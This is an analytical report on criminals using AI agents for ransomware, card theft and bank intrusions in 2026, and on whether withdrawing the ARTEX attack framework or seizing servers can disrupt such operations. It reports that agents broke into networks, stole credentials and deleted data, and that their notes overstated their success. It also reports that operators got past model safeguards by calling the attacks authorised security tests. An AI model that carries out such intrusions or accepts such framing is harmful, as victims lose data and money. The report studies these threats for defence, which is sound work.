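In several attacks since April 2026, AI agents did much of the work between getting into a network and demanding money. In a campaign against online shops, the agents also broke in. People set the goals and supplied the agents with tools and accounts. Most of the evidence comes from security firms, which sell protection against such attacks, but in some cases the firms recovered the criminals' own files.

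### JADEPUFFER

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security firm Sysdig considers the first documented case of a language model running a ransomware attack from start to finish. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator.

The agent used a flaw that had been public for more than a year to enter a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. This server seems to have been a decoy, since it contained text planted to test whether an intruder could read. The agent searched it for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services, then used it to attack a company's database server. It encrypted 1,342 records of settings for the company's software there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases. It sent more than 600 separate pieces of code in all.

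Sysdig's evidence that a model was in control includes the comments in this code, which explained the purpose of each step and which databases would bring the highest return. People rarely annotate commands they will use once, but language models do so by default. The comments alone would be weak evidence, because a person could have pasted in model-written code.

The speed of the corrections is harder to explain that way. At 19:34:36 the agent failed to log in to an administrator account it had just created. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and created it again by a different method, and the next login worked. An ordinary script could have reacted as quickly only if its author had foreseen that fault, and a person who recognised the fault would have struggled to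 write the repair in time. The agent made similar corrections throughout the attack. It also acted on the planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

The agent may not have worked entirely alone. It logged in to the database server with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it find. The operator may have supplied it.

The attack was also not a dependable way to earn money. The agent generated a random encryption key and printed it, but its code never saved the key or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. That may be slightly too strong, because the agent evidently read its commands' output, so the operator's logs could still contain the key. But the key could not restore the databases that the agent had deleted. The agent's code included a comment that it had already copied them to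 another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

The Bitcoin address in the ransom note was also doubtful. Bitcoin's technical documentation uses the same address as an example, so it probably appears many times in language models' training data. It also belongs to a real wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. Or the operator may have owned the wallet and given the agent its address. Sysdig could not tell which, because it could not see the agent's instructions. The note also included an email address, so a victim could have asked how to pay.

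### The operator returns

The operator returned to the same Langflow server with better ransomware within three weeks of Sysdig's report. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a purpose-built program that targets about 180 file types, including those that hold trained AI models. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one such model would cost a company $75,000 to $500,000.

This version could have supported a real ransom demand. It locked the encryption keys with a public key, so only someone with the matching private key could unlock them. The note listed the same email address as before for payment instructions, but no Bitcoin address. Sysdig saw no sign of stolen data, a leak site or a payment portal, so the operator could threaten victims only with the loss of their files.

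The agent still improvised when it failed to download the ransomware to the server. It wrote a series of scripts, correcting the faults in each, and had a working one in under five and a half minutes. Somebody had prepared the ransomware beforehand, perhaps with AI. Clark thinks the operator was investing in reusable tools, which suggests a person was still improving the operation between attacks.

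He had changed his command server but kept his email address and an internet address that Sysdig had published, so exposure evidently had not frightened him into replacing them. If the Langflow server was a decoy, returning to it was also careless, or happened because nobody had checked the target list.

### Aur0ra

Aur0ra, a ransomware group active since about April 2026, divided the work between people and agents more clearly. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos recovered files from Cursor, an AI coding assistant the group used to run its agents.

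The operators gave the agents logins, targets and goals. The agents mapped each network, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further direction. In some networks they gained administrator rights over the system that controls everyone's accounts. Three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. People had broken into the networks beforehand and deployed the ransomware afterwards.

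The operators also supervised the agents. One told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something "less noisy". Another asked it to find the victim's backup servers. To get past the models' safeguards, they described the attacks as authorised security tests. At first they used almost only Anthropic's models, but they later added models from other companies, so they did not depend on one supplier.

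Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* describes a separate study by Gambit Security, which found that the group used an agent against ten victims between 8 April and 26 May. Most of the commands failed on the first attempt. Some worked after several revisions, while others produced only a report of what the agent had tried. Reuters counted at least seven companies with confirmed breaches, according to OODA Loop's *ransomware operator ran cursor agent inside ten victim networks*.

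An operator loses less time to failed commands when an agent retries them, because he doesn't have to sit through each attempt. But every failure can leave a trace that alerts the victim, which is presumably why one operator asked for less noise.

Unlike JADEPUFFER's first attack, Aur0ra had a working way to collect money. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* shows the web panel where a victim and the operator agreed on a payment. CloudSEK and TRM Labs traced that payment into a laundering network that handled money from several victims.

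Agents can also do much of the preparation for an attack. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a criminal who had about 12 agents writing malware and testing it against security products on a rogue device in a customer's network. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. Sophos estimates that they did in days what would have taken a person weeks, although a person reviewed the results. The agents claimed almost complete success in their notes, but Sophos thought the evidence did not fully support this. The same criminal later deployed ransomware and stole data. Sophos is highly confident that Aur0ra's operators used AI to test their tools in the same way.

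### 3AM

Investigators usually don't have the attacker's files, so they have to infer from his behaviour whether he used an agent. Baciu does this in *3AM Hits European Schools* for an attack on British schools by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group. The security firm Bitdefender investigated the attack and published its findings in November 2026.

Baciu separates attacks in which a model writes the malware or helps people write it from "AI-operated" attacks, in which the model itself chooses commands, reads the results and adjusts. He considers the 3AM case a hybrid, mainly because of its timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command and repeated it 41 seconds later. The attacker changed one detail 49 seconds after that, then took another 47 seconds to rewrite the whole command for a different tool. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small change.

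Across nine such retries the delay was between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the command changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this to mean that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries. The commands also tried to reach the school's backup software in a way that did not match the manufacturer's instructions, a mistake typical of a model working from memory.

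The delays were longer than JADEPUFFER's, which ran from 11 to 19 seconds in the login sequence, and long enough for a person to copy an error message into a chatbot and paste back the answer. Baciu acknowledges this possibility, because Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's computer. In that case the model would still have written the repairs, but restarting the attack would require the person who did the copying as well as the program.

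### Attacks on online retailers

Criminals no longer always need people to break in, although the Aur0ra case might suggest that they do. In a campaign against online retailers, three open-source orchestration programs ran almost the entire attack with very little supervision. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the campaign from a server where the operator stored his tools and stolen data.

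Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the operator launched 105 attack projects, and the agents compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. The agents usually got in within a day, often within a few hours. Since July, the campaign had taken at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies and placed card-stealing code on five companies' websites.

Sela puts the cost at about $25 a company. If that was the cost of each attempt, and the 27 breached companies were among the 105 targets, each success cost about $97 (105 × 25 ÷ 27). Volkov, the access broker from St Petersburg, charged up to $1,000 for access to one network. The comparison is rough, because some of the 27 breaches may not have given enough access for a ransomware group to use.

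Some of the evidence comes from the agents' own reports, and Sophos' experience suggests that agents can exaggerate their success. But Gambit also found stolen data on the server and confirmed that real websites contained card-stealing code. According to Sophos, the closest publicly known case to an autonomous attack before this campaign was a Chinese state-sponsored spying operation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did 80% to 90% of the work in that operation, which targeted about 30 organisations.

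Card theft suits unattended agents better than ransomware does. The thief doesn't have to negotiate with the victim or keep a decryption key safe, although someone still has to sell or use the cards. In some breaches, clean-up steps in the agents' playbook mistakenly deleted the company's data. An operator who reuses a playbook repeats its errors until somebody corrects them.

### What criminals say on forums

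Hughes and colleagues found few signs of change across the wider criminal trade. They selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI between November 2022 and 10 December 2025 from a collection of more than 100 million posts on underground forums and chat channels. Two of them analysed 3,203 of these discussions closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others.

Skilled programmers used chatbots to save time on routine coding. Beginners got little from chatbots and did better with ready-made scripts. AI made the most difference in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which already depended on automation and earned little from each victim. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents to run booters, manage botnets or cash out.

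They compared this with two imagined futures. In the first, called "vibercrime", cheap AI-assisted coding brings in more beginners and lets criminals operate with fewer staff, but the business stays much the same. The second is the Stand-Alone Complex, the packaged criminal gang that one person could run. They found elements of both, but mostly saw existing criminals adding AI to what they already did.

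The original data end before any of the 2026 attacks described above, but Hughes and colleagues later added discussions up to 10 July 2026. By then AI-assisted coding was widespread on the forums. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't make the tools produce anything useful, and people who finished a project often couldn't make money from it. Some users discussed agents, mainly for dull administrative work. The researchers concluded that AI had not caused any major structural change in the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026.

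The study's new sample ended only nine days after Sysdig's first report. Aur0ra was using agents by April, but Gambit did not publish its findings until 27 August. The 3AM attacker's retries and the busiest known days of the retail campaign were in September. The study can't show whether these cases were the start of a wider change.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if agents were transforming criminal work, criminals would be selling tools and sharing guides on the forums. The security firm ZeroFox also said in its assessment of JADEPUFFER that it had not yet seen packaged kits for agent-run attacks on sale. This is good evidence against a mass market in such kits. It is weaker evidence about closed groups, which the researchers acknowledge they could not observe. According to Sophos, the operators behind Aur0ra gave their AI technology to associates, so it could spread without being publicly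 advertised. The man or group attacking retailers used open-source programs and did not need to buy a kit. A few capable operators could therefore be doing serious damage even if most forum users have not changed how they work.

### How common are AI-linked attacks?

The security firm Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, and 84% of the victims surveyed said criminals had used AI in ransomware attacks on them. This figure is often quoted and implies that AI use is already normal. The CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* misstates it as a share of attacks.

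The difference could be large, because some organisations suffer several attacks. Suppose every victim had three, and criminals used AI in 46% of them, independently. The share of victims with at least one AI-linked attack would be

1 − (1 − 0.46)³ = 0.84

In this made-up example, AI played a part in fewer than half of the attacks.

The figure also depends on what counts as a link to AI. A criminal who asks a chatbot to correct a phishing email has used AI, and so has one whose agents search the whole network. Victims often can't tell whether criminals used AI in either way. Sophos warns that AI use frequently leaves no trace in the data security firms collect, so many of the survey's answers must be guesses.

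Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* re-examined 86 customer cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that the firm's staff had tagged as involving AI. It confirmed 34 as genuine. In another 25, developers' harmless AI tools had set off alarms, and in the remaining 27 an AI-related keyword appeared only incidentally.

Criminals used AI as a tool in only three of Sophos's 38 confirmed cases, which include four that its analysts had found separately. A person was in charge each time. In the other 35, criminals exploited AI products or their names, typically by offering malware disguised as Claude or another popular AI program. In one of the three cases where criminals used AI, the ransomware encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. Sophos suspects that AI wrote the program but considers the evidence circumstantial. ZeroFox expects autonomous agents to produce more broken demands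 like this.

The 34 confirmed cases out of 86 show how often a tag was right, not how often attackers used AI, because staff would not have tagged an attack in which the AI was invisible. Sophos found no confirmed case of an agent running an intrusion in that review, yet Aur0ra's agents were working in other companies' networks during the same period. Sophos learned the details only when it recovered the group's files in late August. So the true number of agent-run attacks is probably higher than the review suggests, but nothing in the survey shows that it is near 84%.

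### Which tasks still need people

Agents do best at tasks where they can see at once whether a step worked and try again if it didn't. For example, a failed login produces an error message within seconds. But if an agent loses the only key to a victim's encrypted files, nothing alerts it, and the operator may not find out until the victim tries to pay.

The table lists tasks roughly from most to least automated. It describes the cases above, which are too few to show what is typical.

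| Task | Degree of automation | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting failed commands | High | Rewrote commands within seconds in the JADEPUFFER attack; probably did so in the 3AM attack | Sometimes told the agent to change its approach |
| Searching networks and finding passwords | High | Did most of this work for Aur0ra | Supplied the first logins and set goals |
| Writing and testing malware | High, with supervision | Built and tested nearly 80 modules in one case | Reviewed the results |
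| Breaking in | Varies widely | Broke into online retailers almost unattended | Broke in for Aur0ra |
| Deploying ransomware | Varies | Encrypted and deleted data in the first JADEPUFFER attack | Deployed it for Aur0ra |
| Negotiating with victims | Low | May have written a report on stolen data that the DragonForce ransomware group used to press a victim to pay | Agreed the payment in the Aur0ra case |
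| Choosing goals and improving the operation | Low | Ranked databases by value in the JADEPUFFER attack | Gave Aur0ra's agents their targets; apparently prepared better tools for JADEPUFFER |
| Cash-out | None reported | No known role | Moved Aur0ra's money through a laundering network |

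## What happened when the ARTEX attack tool was withdrawn?

The attacker who stole card details from online retailers used orchestration programs that anyone could download. ARTEX is a direct test of whether a developer can take such a program back. Its developer withdrew it in October 2026, three months after release, because attackers were misusing it.

### What ARTEX does

ARTEX automates penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone break into its systems to find weaknesses it can fix. A developer called Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so the user connects one, describes a goal in ordinary language and follows progress on a control panel that runs on their own server. Some agents break the goal into steps and others carry them out, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean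 State Hackers Are Now Running AI*.

This makes ARTEX a software playbook that can be run with the user's choice of model. The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the compatible models. Cheap "Flash" models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were by far the most common on attackers' installations. They were capable enough and complied without visible resistance when a user described the work as penetration testing. An attacker who loses an account with one model company may therefore be able to continue with another company's model.

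### Criminals and state-backed groups

Attacks on South Korean financial institutions came to light on 30 September. They exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). The FBI later put the number of people at about 67,000. On 7 October the security firm CrowdStrike said the culprit was most likely a 26-year-old in China who had used ARTEX and Claude Code, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026).

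He ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, probably through a reseller. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) adds that he ran some Claude Code sessions on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, which are not Anthropic models.

The attacker's motive is uncertain. The FBI calls the campaign financially motivated, but his records reportedly contained no specific plan for making money. Both could be true if he stole the data first and meant to work out later how to sell it.

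Other criminals also adopted ARTEX. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a financially motivated group, Storm-3358, that began using it against financial firms in October. The FBI also links ARTEX to an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which gave the attackers a way into more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

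State-backed groups used ARTEX for different purposes. On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used it, including Storm-3358. Faisal describes two of the others, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, as linked to North Korea, and the remaining three, including Salt Typhoon, as linked to China. Microsoft found that all six used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing. Without it, they could presumably continue more slowly, but a beginner who needs ARTEX to attack a bank could no longer do so.

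### The withdrawal

After news of the bank attacks broke, the developer first added a ban on unauthorised intrusion and data theft to ARTEX's terms of use, according to *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites The Wall Street Journal. The ban is unlikely to deter anyone willing to break into a bank.

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's announcement, Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub. The developer said ARTEX would become closed-source, with no more public versions or maintenance, and disclaimed responsibility for illegal use. Police had no known part in the decision.

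People who already had ARTEX had a restart time of zero. They could keep using it without interruption because it ran on their own servers and used model accounts they had arranged themselves.

New users could still get ARTEX from copies after the original was withdrawn. Any GitHub user can copy a public project, and deleting the original doesn't delete these copies, which are called forks. An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub the same day the original disappeared, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). By 24 November the translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, which are a kind of public bookmark. The original had received an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks, according to the FBI's alert, so the translation had roughly ten times as many.

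The FBI also found that archived copies and a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, were still available. The Hacker News lists ARTEX-Pro among the renamed forks, so the paid edition may not come from the original developer.

The people distributing copies made little effort to hide. Several agreed to be interviewed in late November for *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026). The title of a companion piece, *I’m not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026), quotes a refusal to take down a copy.

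Those copies were still on GitHub, so nobody yet knows what would happen if the company removed every copy it could find. Beginners would probably have more trouble getting ARTEX, but copies would survive on other sites and on people's own computers. Security testers who use it lawfully would also lose it. Closing HackForums' booter section affected many sellers at once, whereas Autumn-27's page was only one of many places to get ARTEX.

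### Did fewer people start using it?

Every ARTEX console displays the same browser icon, even in renamed copies, so researchers can find copies by searching the internet for it. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) and TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* give counts from early November. The Hacker News reports a series of counts from the security firm Intezer for the months before and after the withdrawal.

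| Reported by | Date in 2026 | What researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | 5 November | Systems that had hosted ARTEX | 2,557 |
| Check Point | 5 November | Live consoles open to the public | 1,608 |
| TechRadar | 9 November | Consoles open to the public | More than 1,400 |
| The Hacker News | Week to 24 November | Consoles online | About 4,200 |
| The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | All consoles seen | 8,427 |

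Many of these consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, so the figures don't measure the number of criminals. TechRadar reports that at least a tenth of the consoles were in use alongside other malicious tools. The FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably much higher, because a search of the public internet misses any console behind a firewall.

Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300. The Hacker News concludes that the withdrawal had the opposite of its intended effect.

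That comparison leaves out September, when ARTEX was already spreading quickly. Of the 8,427 consoles, 831 appeared before the withdrawal and 7,596 after it. If July was no busier than August, at least 740 of the 831 appeared between 1 September and 8 October, or roughly 140 a week. Weekly installations had therefore risen at least fourteenfold since August while the original was still on GitHub. After the withdrawal, they rose about eightfold again, to an average of some 1,130. Without the withdrawal, the second rise might have been smaller, larger or the same.

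Intezer also counted internet addresses, so an operator who moved his console to a new server was counted twice. Someone who moved every eight days from 8 October to 24 November would be counted about six times. The 4,200 consoles online in the final week are a better guide to how many were in use at once. That number is more than double Check Point's figure for early November, although the two firms may have searched differently.

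Publicity is the most likely reason for much of the growth. The bank attacks made news about a week before the withdrawal, and warnings from Microsoft and the FBI followed in November. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert, people were forking the English translation about once every two minutes, a rate of around 720 forks a day. The average since the translation appeared was about 150 a day. Ladegaard's study of darknet markets also linked publicity to growth. But a fork takes one click, and many of the people who made one may never have run the program.

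Comparing ARTEX with similar tools that stayed available would have the same flaw as using surviving drug markets as controls, because people who couldn't find ARTEX might have switched to those tools. The counts show that people kept adopting ARTEX after the withdrawal, but they can't show whether the withdrawal slowed adoption.

### What its users left behind

The man suspected of attacking the Korean banks left much of his work in folders open to the internet. CrowdStrike found his ARTEX settings there, along with the histories of his Claude Code sessions and the notes the agent kept between sessions. The targets in these records overlapped with the banks in news reports, so investigators could connect him to the attacks with high confidence. They could also see which models he had used, and probably which reseller had supplied one of them.

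Check Point watched from inside the operators' own consoles. It saw attackers set a goal and then leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little further involvement. Police have rarely had such a direct view of how attackers divide work between themselves and their software.

An investigator has to reach a console before its owner moves or closes it. The median console in Intezer's data stayed reachable for eight days, which is less time than many legal requests take. But this figure probably understates how long consoles last, because thousands had appeared only shortly before the data ended. Only consoles that had appeared by 25 October could reach 30 days in the data, and 1,458 of them did. At 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week, 3,000 to 4,000 would have appeared by that date, so roughly two in five lasted at least a month.

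The open consoles also belong to the less careful users. Anyone who put their console behind a password-protected private network would not appear in these counts, and other users may do the same once they learn that security firms have been watching. A fork's maintainer could also replace the icon.

South Korean police opened an investigation in October, but they would need China's help to arrest someone there. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said on 8 October that it was not familiar with the case.

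### Copies without their original maintainer

While Autumn-27's page existed, users knew where to get the genuine program, but now they have to choose among strangers' copies. At least one copy contained a backdoor, hidden code that lets someone else into the user's computer, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). A cautious user can inspect the code before running it, but the beginners who benefit most from ARTEX are the least able to do that. The National Crime Agency created a similar risk for booter customers when it set up fake sites, but the risk with ARTEX did not keep thousands of people from installing copies.

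ARTEX also has faults that its developer no longer intends to repair. Landymore (2026), in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?*, reports that researchers at the Danish security firm Baldur tricked ARTEX into attacking the computer it was running on, which wasted AI model usage that an attacker would have paid for. In another test, they took control of that computer. Somebody could fix a fault in one fork, but users of other forks would stay exposed until their maintainers fixed it too.

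An unmaintained program can also stop working when a model company changes how other software connects to its models, but this could take a long time to matter. Criminals were still using LockBit 3.0 in 2025, three years after its builder leaked. ARTEX may stay useful longer than most software, because users can make its agents more capable by connecting a better model, without waiting for a new version.

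Other people can also take over the maintenance. The security firm ReversingLabs has examined 184 installations built from 11 forks. AI coding assistants make this work easier, as they did for the administrator of The Gentlemen. Two months after the withdrawal, it is too early to tell whether anyone will maintain a fork long term.

Users who give up on ARTEX have alternatives. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as similar tools that attackers already use. By November, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at US government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. In December, the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to this type of tool in general, according to *FBI warns autonomous AI frameworks target government* (Reyes,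 2026).

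## How much is a takedown worth if the operation can restart within hours?

People who already had ARTEX lost no working time when its developer withdrew it, and half of the booters that returned after the December 2022 seizures were back within 19 hours. If AI agents let more harmful operations recover that quickly, police will have to strike much more often to keep them offline for as long. The simple model below is this reference's own illustration of how much more often, and nobody has tested it against data.

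### Time offline

Suppose police take down an operation L times per year of running time, and it needs R years to restart each time. On average it runs for 1/L years and then spends R years offline, so the share of time it is offline is

R ÷ (1/L + R) = LR ÷ (1 + LR)

L counts only running time because police can't take down an operation that is already offline.

Emotet was offline for 292 days, or 0.8 of a year. If police struck once per year of running time and the operators always needed that long to return, the botnet would be offline 44% of the time (0.8 ÷ 1.8). If they needed only one day, it would be offline 0.3% of the time.

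To get back to 44% downtime, police would have to take the operation down after every 30 hours of running, or 292 times per year of running time. Since each takedown would keep it offline for 24 hours, that works out to about 162 takedowns per calendar year, compared with one every 22 months for an operation that recovers as slowly as Emotet did.

| Restart time | Share of time offline with 1 strike per year of running time | With 12 strikes | With 52 strikes |
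|---|---|---|---|
| 292 days | 44% | 91% | 98% |
| 7 days | 2% | 19% | 50% |
| 1 day | 0.3% | 3% | 12% |
| 1 hour | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

When an operation can restart quickly, each strike adds very little time offline, so the total stays small even though it grows almost in proportion to the number of strikes. Weekly strikes would keep an operation with a one-hour restart offline for less than 1% of the time. A single strike causes much more time offline when restarts are slow, but twelve times as many strikes only about double it.

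### Capacity after the return

Time offline understates the damage if the operation comes back smaller. Suppose a service returns after one day with 15% of its former trade and recovers evenly over the next 42 days. Its lost output, in days, is

1 + (0.85 × 42) ÷ 2 = 18.85

A one-day outage loses the service about 19 days of business. If it is taken down once per year of running time, it loses about 5% of its output, compared with 0.3% if it lost only the day of the outage.

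The 15% is loosely based on the loss of visitors after the December 2022 booter seizures, and the 42 days on the six-week recovery in attacks that followed. The even recovery is an assumption, and it probably overstates the returning sites' recovery because newer booters accounted for much of the rebound.

Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out tools for stealing passwords by email, shows how much a takedown can achieve even if the service never fully stops. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that after the company led an action against Tycoon2FA in early March 2026, the service lost the use of Cloudflare, whose protection had made its pages harder to scan and remove, and moved many of its new sites to Russian .ru addresses. In June it sent 1.2 million messages, 92% below its monthly average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025.

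The takedown can't explain all of that fall. The monthly percentages imply that Tycoon2FA sent about 8.7 million messages in February, so its volume had already shrunk by more than 40% before the takedown. From February to June it fell by 86%. Tycoon2FA still sent messages every month from March to June, but it lost about two months' worth of output over that period if its volume would otherwise have stayed at the February level, and less if it would have kept shrinking anyway.

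No other service replaced Tycoon2FA on the same scale in those months. Criminals made far more fraudulent calls through Microsoft Teams, but most of that growth came before the takedown. By the end of June, weekly attempts were nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, but only about 80% higher than at the start of 2026.

A crew without customers would lose just over one day, rather than the 19 in the first example, unless the takedown also cut off its access to the networks it was attacking.

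### The cost of restarting

A takedown can also ruin an operation by making it pay repeatedly for replacements. Suppose an operator makes $50,000 a month in profit while he is running, and each restart costs him $200,000. One strike every four months of running time takes all his profit. If backups and AI agents reduce the restart cost to $5,000, police have to strike ten times a month to do the same. The general rule is

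Strikes per month that wipe out the profit = monthly profit ÷ restart cost

He would probably quit before his profit reached zero, since he could earn money in other ways. If other work would bring him $20,000 a month, strikes need to cost him only $30,000 a month to make quitting worthwhile. That takes one strike every six or seven months at the higher restart cost, but still six a month at the lower one.

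Offenders don't decide on money alone, though. Most booters have trivial revenues, although Vu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some large ones made thousands of dollars a month. Replacing a domain is cheap by comparison, yet 23 of the 48 booters that the FBI took down in December 2022 never came back. The nuisance or the fear of arrest presumably mattered more to their operators than the price of a new domain.

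van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, analysed a related contest as a game. Two players want to control the same thing, such as a server or a secret key. Either can seize it at any moment by paying a fixed cost, but neither can see who has it until he makes a move himself. A player's score is the share of time he is in control minus what he spends on moves.

If both players move at regular intervals, and each chooses his best speed given the other's, the player with the higher costs ends up with a score of zero. For example, suppose the faster player moves every ten days. The slower player doesn't know when those moves will come, so each time he seizes control he keeps it for five days on average. If a move costs him more than five days of control are worth, he does better not to play.

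van Dijk and colleagues were advising companies, and recommended making defensive moves, such as changing passwords or resetting servers, so cheap and frequent that attackers give up. The same reasoning can work against police. If a restart costs a criminal $5,000 and a takedown takes investigators most of a year, police are the player with the higher costs. The comparison isn't exact. A criminal usually notices at once when police seize his servers, and police pursue crime for reasons other than a score.

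Moving on a regular timetable is also dangerous in the game, because an opponent who learns when the last move was made can wait for the next one and respond immediately afterwards. Random timing removes this advantage. Police tend to act against booters shortly before Christmas, because attacks on online games rise over the holidays. The large seizures of 2018, 2022 and 2024 all came in December, so a careful operator can have a spare domain ready by then.

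### The slowest part decides

An operation has several parts, and its operator can replace some of them at the same time. If he works on all of them at once, the restart takes as long as the slowest one. In this example, police have removed a crew's staff, servers and cash-out arrangements together:

| Part | Days to replace now | Days after automating staff and servers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 90 | 1 |
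| Servers | 7 | 1 |
| Cash-out | 21 | 21 |
| Whole operation | 90 | 21 |

With one takedown per year of running time, the share of time offline falls from 20% to 5%. Automating only the servers would not have shortened the outage, because the crew would still have waited 90 days for staff. Once cash-out is the slowest part, better agents shorten the outage only if they can also find a new way to launder money.

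Automation also changes which target is worth hitting. Removing the staff used to stop the crew for 90 days and now stops it for one, while disrupting the cash-out still stops it for 21. Police who keep targeting the parts that agents can restore will achieve less and less disruption for the same work.

Some jobs have to wait for others. For example, Emotet's operators needed servers before they could control any infected machines. If the crew had to replace everything in sequence, the restart time would fall from 118 days to 23. Most operations can probably do some jobs at the same time but must do others in sequence.

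*FlipThem* extends the game to several resources and distinguishes cases where a player needs all of them from cases where one is enough. A criminal normally needs every essential part to work at once, so police can stop him by removing any one of them. This favours the police as long as they can reach at least one essential part that is slow to replace.

The evidence from real operations suggests very different times for different parts:

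| Part | Evidence on restart time | How far agents could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Playbook and orchestration software | None for people who already had ARTEX | Already almost nothing |
| Model | Time to load a saved open-weight model, or to open an account with another supplier | Little, because it depends on computing power and suppliers |
| Servers | Median of 19 to 42 hours for booters that returned; about an hour for the fastest | Could automate the set-up, but still need a willing host |
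| Credentials for victims' networks | Usually within a day in the attacks on online retailers | A great deal; agents broke in themselves |
| Infected machines | A few weeks before TrickBot began to revive; 292 days for Emotet | Possibly a great deal, if agents can find and infect machines unaided |
| Reputation | LockBit had not regained its position after two and a half years | Very little, though some crews don't need one |
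| Cash-out | No reliable measurement; the 21 days above are an assumption | No known case |

These recovery times come from different kinds of crime, and some of the operations had lost several parts at once. Even so, a crew that needs only the first four parts could plausibly recover in about a day, while one that relies on a large botnet or a trusted name could need months. AI agents may matter most by letting criminals do without the parts that take longest to replace. For example, the attacker who targeted online retailers had no known affiliates and didn't need a botnet to break in.

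Infected machines could also become harder to disable. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes "agentic implants", small AI models or control programs that an attacker installs on a victim's computer. These implants could make decisions without waiting for instructions, so seizing the command server would not stop them. Police would have to clean each machine, which is slow even when owners cooperate. Google has reported early examples of malware that uses AI, but not a botnet that works this way.

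In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) consider agents that set up their own infrastructure and obtain computing power and money. An agent that could do all this would shorten even the longest times in the table. None of the agents in the JADEPUFFER, Aur0ra or online retail attacks is known to have done so.

### How often can police strike?

Police and companies carry out far fewer than 162 strikes a year against a single operation. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, one of the most active private groups in this field, has filed around 40 cases since 2008, according to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026). That is about two a year across all its targets.

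A single takedown can be very large. In October 2026 Microsoft acted against three Chinese-language phishing operations, YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man. It took control of more than 100,000 domains, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft і Японія викрили мережу кіберзлочинців* (2026). But the investigation had begun in late 2025, when Japanese police alerted the company. Since January the three operations had helped criminals send more than 750 million messages to Microsoft's customers, according to Greig's *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (2026).

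EvilTokens, a phishing service that used AI to choose victims and decide whom to impersonate, hit thousands of organisations in six months. *Microsoft takes down 'EvilTokens' hacker service that used AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the September 2026 action against it led to two arrests in Britain and the seizure of 50 websites. Six months is quick for an investigation, but an operation that runs for six months between takedowns and takes a day to restart is offline for about 0.5% of the time.

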